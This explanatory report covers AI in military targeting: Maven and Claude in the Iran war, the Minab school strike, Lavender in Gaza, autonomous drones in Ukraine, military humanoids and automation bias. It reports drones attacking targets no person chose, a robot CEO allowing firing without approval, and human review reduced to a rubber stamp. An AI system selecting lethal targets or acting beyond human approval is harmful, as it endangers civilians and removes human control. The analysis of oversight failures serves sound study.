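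An analyst then identifies the object by checking the label against other intelligence, such as intercepted radio signals. The analyst can reject the label, but may never notice a launcher that the software misses. The software can also mistake one object for another. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while the Pentagon's software did so about 60 per cent of the time, and under 30 per cent in snow. Newer models are probably more accurate.

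The launcher goes into a database of thousands of potential targets. Central Command also keeps a "no-strike" list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Software can rank the targets by military value, but commanders decide what counts as valuable and what to attack first.

A specialist called a weaponeer chooses a suitable munition, such as a bunker-buster for an underground command post. If the target is a launcher that may soon drive away, software can list the aircraft nearby and compare how far each must fly, how soon it could strike and whether it has enough fuel. The software ranks the options, and a person picks one.

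Planners also estimate how many civilians the strike would kill by combining a model of the weapon's blast with assumptions about who is likely to be in the surrounding buildings at that hour. Most of this calculation is older than modern AI, and the estimate will be too low if the warehouse has a night shift the planners don't know about. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strike.

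The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then approves or refuses it. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target, Defense One reports. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. Staff turn the plan into orders for aircrews, typically working two days ahead. A planned target may therefore wait a day or more between selection and attack, which leaves time to check it again if someone is assigned to do so.

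After the strike, software helps analysts judge from new images whether the weapon destroyed the target, and a person decides whether to attack again. The images can show that the warehouse has collapsed, but they rarely show who was inside.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military increasingly does all this in one program, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. In February 2024 a Central Command official said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for that month's strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, describes this as the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes.

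Maven shows maps, sensor feeds, targets and available weapons on one screen. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In March 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, showed how a user can turn an object in an image into a target with three clicks and then compare ways to attack it, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. Staff used to move the same information by hand between eight or nine systems.

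Maven has grown quickly. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract rose from US$480 million in May 2024 to nearly US$1.3 billion a year later, when Maven had more than 20,000 users. CSIS estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users in 2026, assuming the number kept doubling every six months, as Palantir says it had. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to give Maven a permanent place in its budget by the end of September. The budget request for 2027 included US$2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

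Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that by September 2026 all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, were using Maven. The Pentagon was extending it to supplies, troop readiness and budgets. Decisions in these areas can matter as much as the choice of targets, because an artillery battery cannot fire without shells. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how similar software could help to resupply ammunition and found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

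The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The result is impressive evidence about speed and staffing, but it doesn't establish that the smaller team chose the right targets as often. A smaller team also has far fewer people who might notice something odd about a target.

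### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Some of Maven's newer functions use a large language model. During the war in Iran, that model was Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir had made available on the Pentagon's classified networks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, says language models can look for patterns in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action.

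US forces reportedly also used Claude, through an unspecified Palantir system, in the operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. CSIS's summary of the reporting does not describe what Claude contributed, so it provides little evidence of how much US forces delegated to Claude.

Reports on Iran are more detailed but differ slightly. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites *The Washington Post*'s sources, who said that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Decoder reports that Claude itself suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

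That number is close to the total that US forces struck that day with Maven's help, so it may reflect the whole system's output, not Claude's alone. The models that find vehicles in satellite images are separate from the language model and make different errors. An image model may label a lorry as a launcher, while a language model may leave out the author's doubts when it summarises a report.

Central Command found Claude useful enough to rely on it hours after President Trump, in a dispute with Anthropic, ordered agencies to stop using it. But a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

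### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

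The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not published its findings by 23 October 2026, so there was no official American account of AI's role in the strike. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections to publish them. Most of the public information about the investigation comes from anonymous sources.

Two news reports on the strike on a school in Iran broadly agree that the original mistake was that US records still listed the school as a military site. In a March *Washington Post* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said people had worked from outdated information.

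Accounts differ on whether planners had a chance to notice. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's computer systems did not share it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting platform displayed alerts. Both accounts could be true, since the warnings concerned old data in general and the analyst's note concerned one building.

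Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for Maven. They said that it used the faulty record and included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. They also said that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically reduced the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent such accidents. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but that is his own assessment.

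If Bloomberg's account is right, the software passed on a human error and made it look more credible. It is unclear whether a slower process would have caught the error. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without this kind of software, because planners had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved. Defense One inferred from Minab that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check it. That is plausible, but the Pentagon has published nothing that confirms it, and the cuts to the civilian-harm team could explain much of the failure.

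### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's systems became public mainly through the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings to bomb, while Lavender "marks people", according to Abraham, quoted in Common Dreams. Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their phone habits and contacts, and scored other residents of Gaza by how closely they matched. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked man went home, often to his family, according to The Conversation.

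*Israel’s lethal AI* (Nover) summarises reports that Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 people and had a known error rate of about 10 per cent. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been flagged by mistake. We cannot calculate the number of deaths from this figure because the military did not attack everyone on the list. The error rate reportedly came from a manual check of a few hundred cases and measured how often Lavender was wrong about a person's links to armed groups. Whether each person was a lawful target is a separate legal question.

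During the early weeks of the war, officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each person before authorising a bombing, and mainly checked that the target was male, according to a passage reprinted in Longreads (2024). One of Abraham's sources called this a "rubber stamp". At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check would catch a woman Lavender had flagged by mistake, but not a male police officer or a man who had been given a militant's old phone.

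The military reportedly accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member and tended to bomb these men at home (Fortune, 2024). Software estimated how many other people were in the house, often inaccurately. Abraham reported that if half of a neighbourhood's residents seemed to have fled, the program would count a house that normally held ten people as holding five. This is the same mistake as Robodebt's income averaging. A figure that is right for the whole neighbourhood can be wrong for nearly every house in it, because one family may have left while another took in relatives.

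The Israeli military disputes much of this. In a statement that *The Guardian* published in April 2024, it denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that it does not strike when it expects civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

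The two sides disagree partly about what to call the software, since a database that scores people can serve as a target list if officers use it as one. They also contradict each other about how carefully people checked its output. Abraham's sources were anonymous, but several gave similar accounts, and the military has an interest in denying them. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected would do much to settle how careful the checks were.

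### Why jamming encourages autonomy

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio and receives steering commands in return. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the drone cannot pick out the commands and may crash or miss. The link often fails in the last few hundred metres, because defenders place jammers near whatever they want to protect and because hills and buildings block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. A drone that does not need a link to its operator can continue its attack even if the signal is jammed or blocked.

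Armies can respond to jamming in several ways. They can connect the drone to its pilot with a thin fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed but limits the drone's range and can snag. They can have the pilot choose a target while the radio still works, and the drone then uses its own camera and computer to follow the target until impact. As with a fire-and-forget missile, a person has picked the target. Or they can let the drone search for a target by itself, which is useful when jamming covers the whole area or the target is too far behind the front for a pilot to see it before losing contact.

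Smith notes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that earlier drones could already navigate, continue under jamming and complete an attack once a person had chosen the target. Jamming is therefore a strong reason to automate a drone's steering but a weaker one to automate its choice of target. A drone that only steers itself and one that also chooses its target may differ only in a software setting.

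Both sides in Ukraine have moved toward drones that can attack without an operator. Soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade say they use Bumblebee drones made by Swift Beat, former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company. The drone's AI can pick out a target within a base and follow it until impact, with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). A Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 also had no link to an operator. As more of these drones get through, jammers become less useful, and defenders have to shoot the drones down or fool their cameras with decoys.

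In the ten-drone attack near Bakhmut, AI did more than follow a target that a pilot had chosen. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a drone company, says his side launched the drones towards the battlefield and switched them to an AI mode that searched a defined area and attacked what it found. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". People chose the area and time of the attack, but did not select the soldiers who were killed.

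This account depends heavily on Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents it as a weapons maker's claim. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) calls it the first confirmed case, but AI wrote that summary. The drones sent back no video, so somebody must have established the deaths another way. There may have been an earlier case. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a data link, were among the weapons that pursued retreating fighters in Libya. The panel did not establish whether the drones chose their own targets or killed anybody.

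What Kokhanovskyy describes is technically quite easy. A small onboard computer can recognise a person or vehicle, and a drone that can follow a target already has most of the equipment it needs to look for one. It is much harder to make a drone that can tell a soldier from a farmer, or notice that a soldier is surrendering. An army can partly avoid that problem by using such drones only where it believes there are no civilians, but if it is wrong, the drones may attack civilians.

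### Does AI make strikes more precise or more numerous?

A strike is precise in one sense if the weapon hits the point it was aimed at, and guided weapons did this well long before Maven. But protecting civilians also depends on choosing the right target. A cruise missile that hits a school because records list the building as a naval base is precise only in the first sense. AI could improve the choice of target by combining more evidence, or worsen it by making weak evidence look stronger than it is.

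AI has clearly made choosing targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war, half of which were attacked. In Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Steven Feldstein, a scholar of military technology, told CFR, an American foreign policy institute, that this scale set the Iran war apart from earlier uses of AI targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and Lebanon.

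An increase in the number of attacks can outweigh an improvement in accuracy. Suppose a headquarters attacks 100 targets a day and 10 per cent of them are mistakes, which makes 10 wrong strikes. If software halves the error rate but raises the number of attacks to 1,000 a day, there are 50 wrong strikes a day. Supporters could fairly reply that a faster campaign may end a war sooner, or that the army would have attacked the same 1,000 targets anyway over a longer period. If it would have, the software prevented 50 of 100 mistakes.

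Besides AI, the number of strikes also depends on aircraft, bombs and political permission. Stanley said in September that the Iran war had revealed a need to plan operations around the next 90 days' stock of munitions. In Gaza, people decided how many civilian deaths to accept. With a limit of zero, the same list of names would have led to far fewer bombings. But the policy would have been difficult to carry out without software, because analysts could not have researched 37,000 people by hand in a few weeks.

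The White House said that all its targets in Iran were legitimate, while *The New York Times* and others documented the destruction of civilian facilities. Critics blamed an overreliance on AI, but the damage alone does not show whether software, old intelligence or a deliberate decision was responsible. The ICRC says in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) that new military technologies often increase the risks to civilians instead of making battlefields safer.

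Minab also shows how AI could make targeting more accurate. Semafor reported that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, and that public information identified the site as a school. Software is good at comparing old and new images, and could do this for every site on a target list before a war begins. That would save lives only if commanders removed the doubtful sites or waited for someone to check them.

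## What do humanoid robots add to the risk?

The armed forces that used targeting software in Iran and Gaza still needed people to load weapons, guard bases and search buildings. Humanoid robots could in principle take over some of that work, but they can't yet do much of it. There is no documented case of an army putting an armed humanoid into regular service, or of a government authorizing a humanoid to make official decisions.

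### Foundation's Phantom

Foundation Future Industries, a startup in San Francisco, makes the best-documented military humanoid, the Phantom MK-1. It is about the size of a man, at 5 feet 9 inches (175 cm) and 176 pounds (80 kg), according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son wants*. It can carry 44 pounds (20 kg), walks at 1.7 metres a second and costs about US$150,000 to buy or US$100,000 a year to lease.

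Foundation uses large language models to turn instructions into robot movement. If an operator tells the robot to carry a box from a truck to a storeroom, one model interprets the goal and plans steps such as walking to the truck, gripping the box and finding the door. A second model, called a "world model", predicts how the surroundings will respond, such as whether the box will tip over. Engineers train it on internet videos and the robot's own practice. The program then sends commands to the motors and adjusts them as the cameras pick up changes. An operator can also take over by remote control. The BBC feature *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, republished by Hiru News, describes the two models.

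Foundation's policy requires a person to approve any use of lethal force. But its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told the BBC he would make exceptions where firing without approval might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe. Even when a person must approve lethal force, the software of a robot searching a building may decide which rooms to enter first and whether to report a shape behind a curtain as an armed man.

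Foundation could keep this policy while pursuing its aim of relying less on remote control over time, although The Next Web sees a tension between the two. For example, a robot could learn to climb stairs by itself while a person still approved every shot. However, as with drones, a small software change may later be enough to remove the need for approval.

In February 2026, Foundation sent two MK-1s to Ukraine, where they mainly carried supplies in dangerous areas. Pathak said the trial showed the robots' potential. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*, it also showed that they were not waterproof and that their batteries ran down too quickly for wide use. The MK-1 that the BBC's reporter saw in San Francisco was playing with children's blocks to generate training data. It had no battery or proper wrists and could not get up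 after a fall.

Accounts differ on whether the Ukrainian trial involved weapons. Pathak told the BBC that it included weaponisation, while InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) describes only non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. Earlier in the year, The Next Web reported that no humanoid had fired a weapon in a conflict.

Foundation presented a second model, the MK-2, in November 2026. The company says the robot resists rain and dust, carries up to 91 kg and can learn a task from as few as 60 demonstrations. Foundation's previous forecasts were much too optimistic. It planned to build 10,000 robots in 2026, but by Pathak's own count it had rolled out about ten by September (Tangermann, 2026, *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*). It now hopes to begin early production of the MK-2 at the start of 2027.

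Money problems may delay that. The company failed to pay its staff on 30 October (Wilkins, 2026, *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*). A co-founder whom Pathak fired in November is now suing (Faisal, 2026, *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit*), and no court has ruled on the claims.

Foundation also has US$24 million in research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force, at least some of which it acquired by buying Boardwalk Robotics. The contracts pay for tests, including tests of how robots might break into enemy positions, not for a robot army. Pathak says the American tests involve handling weapons but not firing them.

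### The US Army's competition and China's programmes

The US Army surveyed the rest of the industry through its xTechHumanoid competition. It offered a top prize of US$75,000, half the price of one Phantom, and up to US$1.25 million for follow-on contracts (Hepburn, 2025, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*). The Army received 103 entries, invited ten finalists to a live test and announced five winners in September 2026. Only one of the five entered a complete robot. The others offered two power systems, fingertip sensors and software, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026).

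The winning robot, Alex, has 29 joints and ballistic protection, and combines AI with human control. It comes from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, a non-profit research centre. Even so, Robert Griffin, a senior researcher there, said that each of the Army's requirements was beyond current technology (Terrill, 2026, *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*). No robot can run at 28 miles an hour, roughly Usain Bolt's top speed, while carrying 50 pounds and operating for 24 hours.

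Chinese manufacturers shipped about 95 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, according to Reuters' *From dance floor to war*, so China has far more of them to draw on. Some ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt at a robot games in August 2026, but running on a track doesn't show that they can cross rubble or shell craters. Reuters reviewed more than 100 military and company documents and found that research was accelerating, but found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational unit.

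One of those documents, a 2025 paper from China's National University of Defense Technology, models an assault in which six robots clear an occupied building room by room alongside soldiers. The robots could be humanoids, robot dogs or vehicles. The researchers expected suitable equipment to be available within five to ten years. They did not specify how the robots would deal with civilians, one of the hardest problems in a real building. An article in the Chinese army's newspaper the same year discussed letting a robot fire at a person after a human had verified the target.

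Norinco, a state arms maker, advertises a full-size humanoid called Fuxi for sentry duty and reconnaissance, and says a person can control it remotely. At an event in Nanjing, the army showed a robot that copied the movements of a person wearing motion sensors, according to NextGen Defense. A robot controlled this way makes hardly any decisions itself, because its operator makes them.

Other publicity provides little evidence of what the robots can do. The Chinese command responsible for operations around Taiwan released an AI-generated film of humanoids and robot dogs overwhelming the island's defences. Viral videos of a Chinese humanoid army were also AI fakes, according to The Next Web.

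### Why wheels, tracks and drones still dominate

Ukraine's wheeled and tracked robots carried out more than 66,000 missions between January and mid-July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots* (2026). Most missions deliver food, ammunition and other supplies, but some evacuate the wounded or use remote-controlled weapons. In April, Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots*. None of the 67 new ground robot models that the defence ministry approved in the first half of the year walked on two legs.

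Price is one reason. By mid-2026 a government marketplace had supplied 1,028 ground robots for US$11.7 million, or about US$11,400 each. One Phantom humanoid costs as much as 13 of them, so an army that expects to lose robots every day will usually prefer the ground robots.

Balance is another problem for humanoid robots. A wheeled robot can stop, turn off its motors and stay upright, but a standing humanoid has to keep adjusting its joints, which uses power. Foundation promises six hours of running time for the MK-2, which Griffin told the BBC would be "very impressive". A fall may also break a humanoid, whereas drones can fly over the mud and rubble where it might fall.

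A humanoid's hands may matter more than its legs. Legs could help on stairs and in tunnels or ships, but robot dogs can climb stairs too. Armies already own huge numbers of guns, vehicles and tools that people operate by hand, and a capable humanoid could use them without modification. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, proposed humanoids that would reload machine guns, replace batteries and install sensors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'*. These are sensible first jobs because the robot doesn't have to recognise an enemy. Fedorov reportedly also has a much more ambitious goal, which is for a humanoid to kill a Russian soldier within six months of the project's launch.

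Ukraine's government has also opened a grant competition for combat humanoids, though the sums are small. Humanoids share a budget of just over 100 million hryvnias (about US$2.4 million) with laser air defence, radars and other projects, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*.

Humanoid robots are best suited to places such as basements, where remote control works poorly. An army would therefore have the same reason to let them act without an operator as it has with jammed drones. Those basements may contain families sheltering from the fighting or soldiers trying to surrender, and a robot would have to recognise them at close range and in poor light.

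### Guarding and policing

A welfare office can use software to stop a family's payments, but evicting the family still takes a bailiff. Humanoid robots could eventually do some of this physical work. A government with enough of them would depend less on guards, police officers and soldiers, whose refusal to obey has sometimes restrained rulers.

Some institutions are already considering such jobs. A 2025 competition at the Chinese defence university included a scenario in which robots check identities, inspect discipline and patrol military bases. Foundation wants Phantoms to patrol the US border with Mexico and alert human agents to possible crossings, but the Department of Homeland Security said it had no pilot project or contract with the company, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026). The Chinese manufacturer UBTech plans to put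 humanoids along China's border with Vietnam.

The robots that police have used mostly attract attention and give information. In 2017 Dubai's police introduced a robot with a human-shaped upper body on wheels and a touchscreen for reporting crimes and paying fines. In early 2025 a humanoid joined officers on patrol in Shenzhen, where it waved at passers-by. Later that year the Chinese city of Hangzhou put a robot at a road junction to give hand signals and remind cyclists to wear helmets. Drivers are supposed to follow its signals, but these match the traffic lights, so the robot has little or no discretion.

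Police can already use force with robots that aren't humanoid. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives attached to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. Drones can watch a crowd, and an armed vehicle can block a road. A human shape would matter more for tasks such as searching a flat or handcuffing a suspect, which require strong but careful hands near frightened people. Dean Fankhauser, who runs a marketplace for humanoids, told the BBC that current commercial models can barely pack goods in a warehouse, let alone open a door.

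### Do people trust humanlike machines more?

Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, finds the human form "extra worrying". She argues that as civilian humanoids become common, people may see them as familiar and trustworthy and fail to notice danger. Experiments support part of her argument, showing that people often trust robots too much, but making the robot look more human seems to increase that trust only a little.

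In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested more than 500 people in a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw a series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

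In the first of Holbrook's two experiments, a robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. In the second, participants trusted the most humanlike virtual robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. The large effect came from hearing a second opinion when participants were unsure, and ordinary decision-support software can have the same effect.

Obedience shows a similar pattern. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Kerstin Haring and colleagues (2021) gave people a dull visual search task and had a coach urge them to continue whenever they asked to stop. The coach was a person, a small humanoid called Nao or a modified Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum. A second study added a larger, two-armed robot and recruited people from an institution with a strict chain of command. In both studies, some participants continued at a robot's urging for up to 11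 minutes. Participants complied more with the human coach, and how human a robot looked had only a weak effect.

An earlier experiment by Derek Cormier and colleagues compared a human experimenter with a Nao, a plastic humanoid robot less than 60 cm tall. They asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand, a task that could last 80 minutes. With the human experimenter, 86 per cent obeyed to the end, compared with 46 per cent with the robot. The gap is large and the sample is small, but 46 per cent is still a high rate of obedience to a robot that size.

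A robot's apparent job may matter more than its shape. Serena Booth and colleagues placed a wheeled robot outside a locked student residence at Harvard and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Three of the 16 people who were alone let it in, compared with 16 of 21 when it appeared to be delivering food. A police badge might also make people more likely to comply with a robot, whether or not it is humanoid.

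None of these robots was armed or frightening. People might obey an armed humanoid out of fear, whether or not they trust it, and experiments with a Nao cannot measure that.

### One flaw across a fleet

Robots that run the same software can share the same flaw, so an attacker who finds it may be able to use it against the whole fleet. Human guards are also vulnerable, but an attacker usually has to bribe or deceive them one by one.

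Security researchers have found serious flaws in commercial humanoids. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots from Unitree, a leading Chinese manufacturer, including its G1 and H1 humanoids. The flaw was in the Bluetooth system that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi. It let an attacker within range take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby without using the internet. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had completed most of the fixes.

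In a separate study, Makris and Finisterre examined the G1 with Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics. They found that the robot sent data about its condition, such as battery levels and joint temperatures, to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its user. This data is fairly harmless in a university laboratory, but in a war it could help an enemy work out when a unit is active and how many of its robots are fit to use.

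These findings do not prove that Phantom or Fuxi has similar flaws. Military buyers can demand stricter testing and keep their robots off public networks, although a robot that rarely connects waits longer for urgent software fixes. Capture is harder to prevent, since armies lose equipment in every war. eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026) warns that captured robots could expose sensitive data. An enemy could also search one for flaws in the software that all the others run.

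Drones and wheeled robots have the same problem, so the human shape does not cause it. But a humanoid with good hands could do more damage inside a barracks or ministry, because it could open doors, use computers and pick up weapons. The MK-1's weak hands and short battery life limit both this danger and the robot's usefulness.

A manufacturer, a minister or a dishonest engineer who controls the software updates could change the behaviour of thousands of robots in one night, without needing to find a security flaw. An army can reduce that risk by requiring several people to approve each update and by testing it on a few robots before installing it on the rest.

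## Does a human who approves each decision keep control?

Foundation promises that a person will approve lethal force, just as an officer formally approves American air strikes. Whoever gives the approval keeps control only if they can tell when the machine is wrong and can act on it. The evidence suggests that this depends heavily on how much time and independent information they have.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

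Suppose a system makes N recommendations, a share e of them are wrong, and a reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones. The number of errors that pass is:

N × e × (1 − c)

The figures reported for Lavender, the Israeli system that marked suspected militants, were 37,000 recommendations and an error rate of 10 per cent.

| Share of errors caught (c) | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
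| 0 | 0 | 3,700 |
| 0.5 | 1,850 | 1,850 |
| 0.9 | 3,330 | 370 |

At the reported 20 seconds each, the reviews take 206 hours in all three rows, so readers cannot tell from the time spent how many errors the officers caught. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take nearly 6,200 hours, or about 15 weeks for ten officers working full time.

This only illustrates the scale, because c is unknown. The 20-second figure is also disputed. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. If so, commanders had made much of the decision before any officer reviewed a target.

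Making the machine more accurate may also make its reviewers worse at catching errors. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Part of the problem is that people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in simulated baggage scans. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did. If Lavender's error rate fell from 10 to 5 per cent, but its reviewers became complacent and caught 70 per cent of errors instead of 90, the number of errors they missed would rise from 370 to 555.

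The formula also leaves out the harm reviewers do when they overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, explain that the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

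### Why approval becomes a formality

Software can produce recommendations much faster than an organisation can hire people to check them. If 20 soldiers do the targeting work that once took 2,000, as in the US Army's exercises with Maven, each handles a hundred times as many targets. Checking soon becomes the slowest step, so a manager who wants more output will be tempted to shorten it.

More time helps little if the reviewer sees only what the system shows them. The British Post Office prosecuted 736 postmasters because faulty accounting software showed money missing from their branches. Kahn and colleagues say that users accepted the software's errors despite substantial contrary evidence, and found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong. A reviewer who checked a shortfall against the same software would have found the same shortfall.

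Reviewers may also expect more blame for one kind of mistake than for another. An official who wrongly rejects a fraud warning can be blamed personally, while one who confirms a false warning can blame the software. Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to overrule the software. A judge who ignores advice to release a defendant who would have behaved well is unlikely to hear about the mistake, but a released defendant who commits a murder may make front-page news.

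Skills fade when people seldom use them. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers who controlled Patriot air defence missiles had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". An officer needs these skills when the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile.

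Military reviewers also face rivals who may move faster. If one army takes two minutes to approve a strike and its enemy takes ten seconds, the slower army may lose its launcher before it fires. Both might prefer a slower pace, but neither wants to slow down alone. A welfare office has no such rival, and its time pressure comes mostly from its budget and backlog, which a government can change.

### What the experiments found

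In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the simple military task of judging, in 7 or 10 seconds, whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and randomly made its advice right or wrong.

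People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those who knew somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the differences are fairly small, and switching was often right. The average participant got only 53 per cent of the practice images right, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to prefer their own answer.

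In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

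This is good news for armies, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. The cadets also knew more about AI and were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice images right against the civilians' 52 per cent. The difference remained after adjusting for both, but cadets differ from civilians in many other ways.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably exaggerates their distrust, because the cadets' total of 516 trials seems to include cases where a cadet kept an answer that the AI agreed with. That total is close to the number of easier rounds in which the cadets would have received any AI advice.

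In both experiments, people had to answer before they saw the advice. If an approval screen shows the recommendation first, the reviewer can skip that step and may follow bad advice more often than these participants did.

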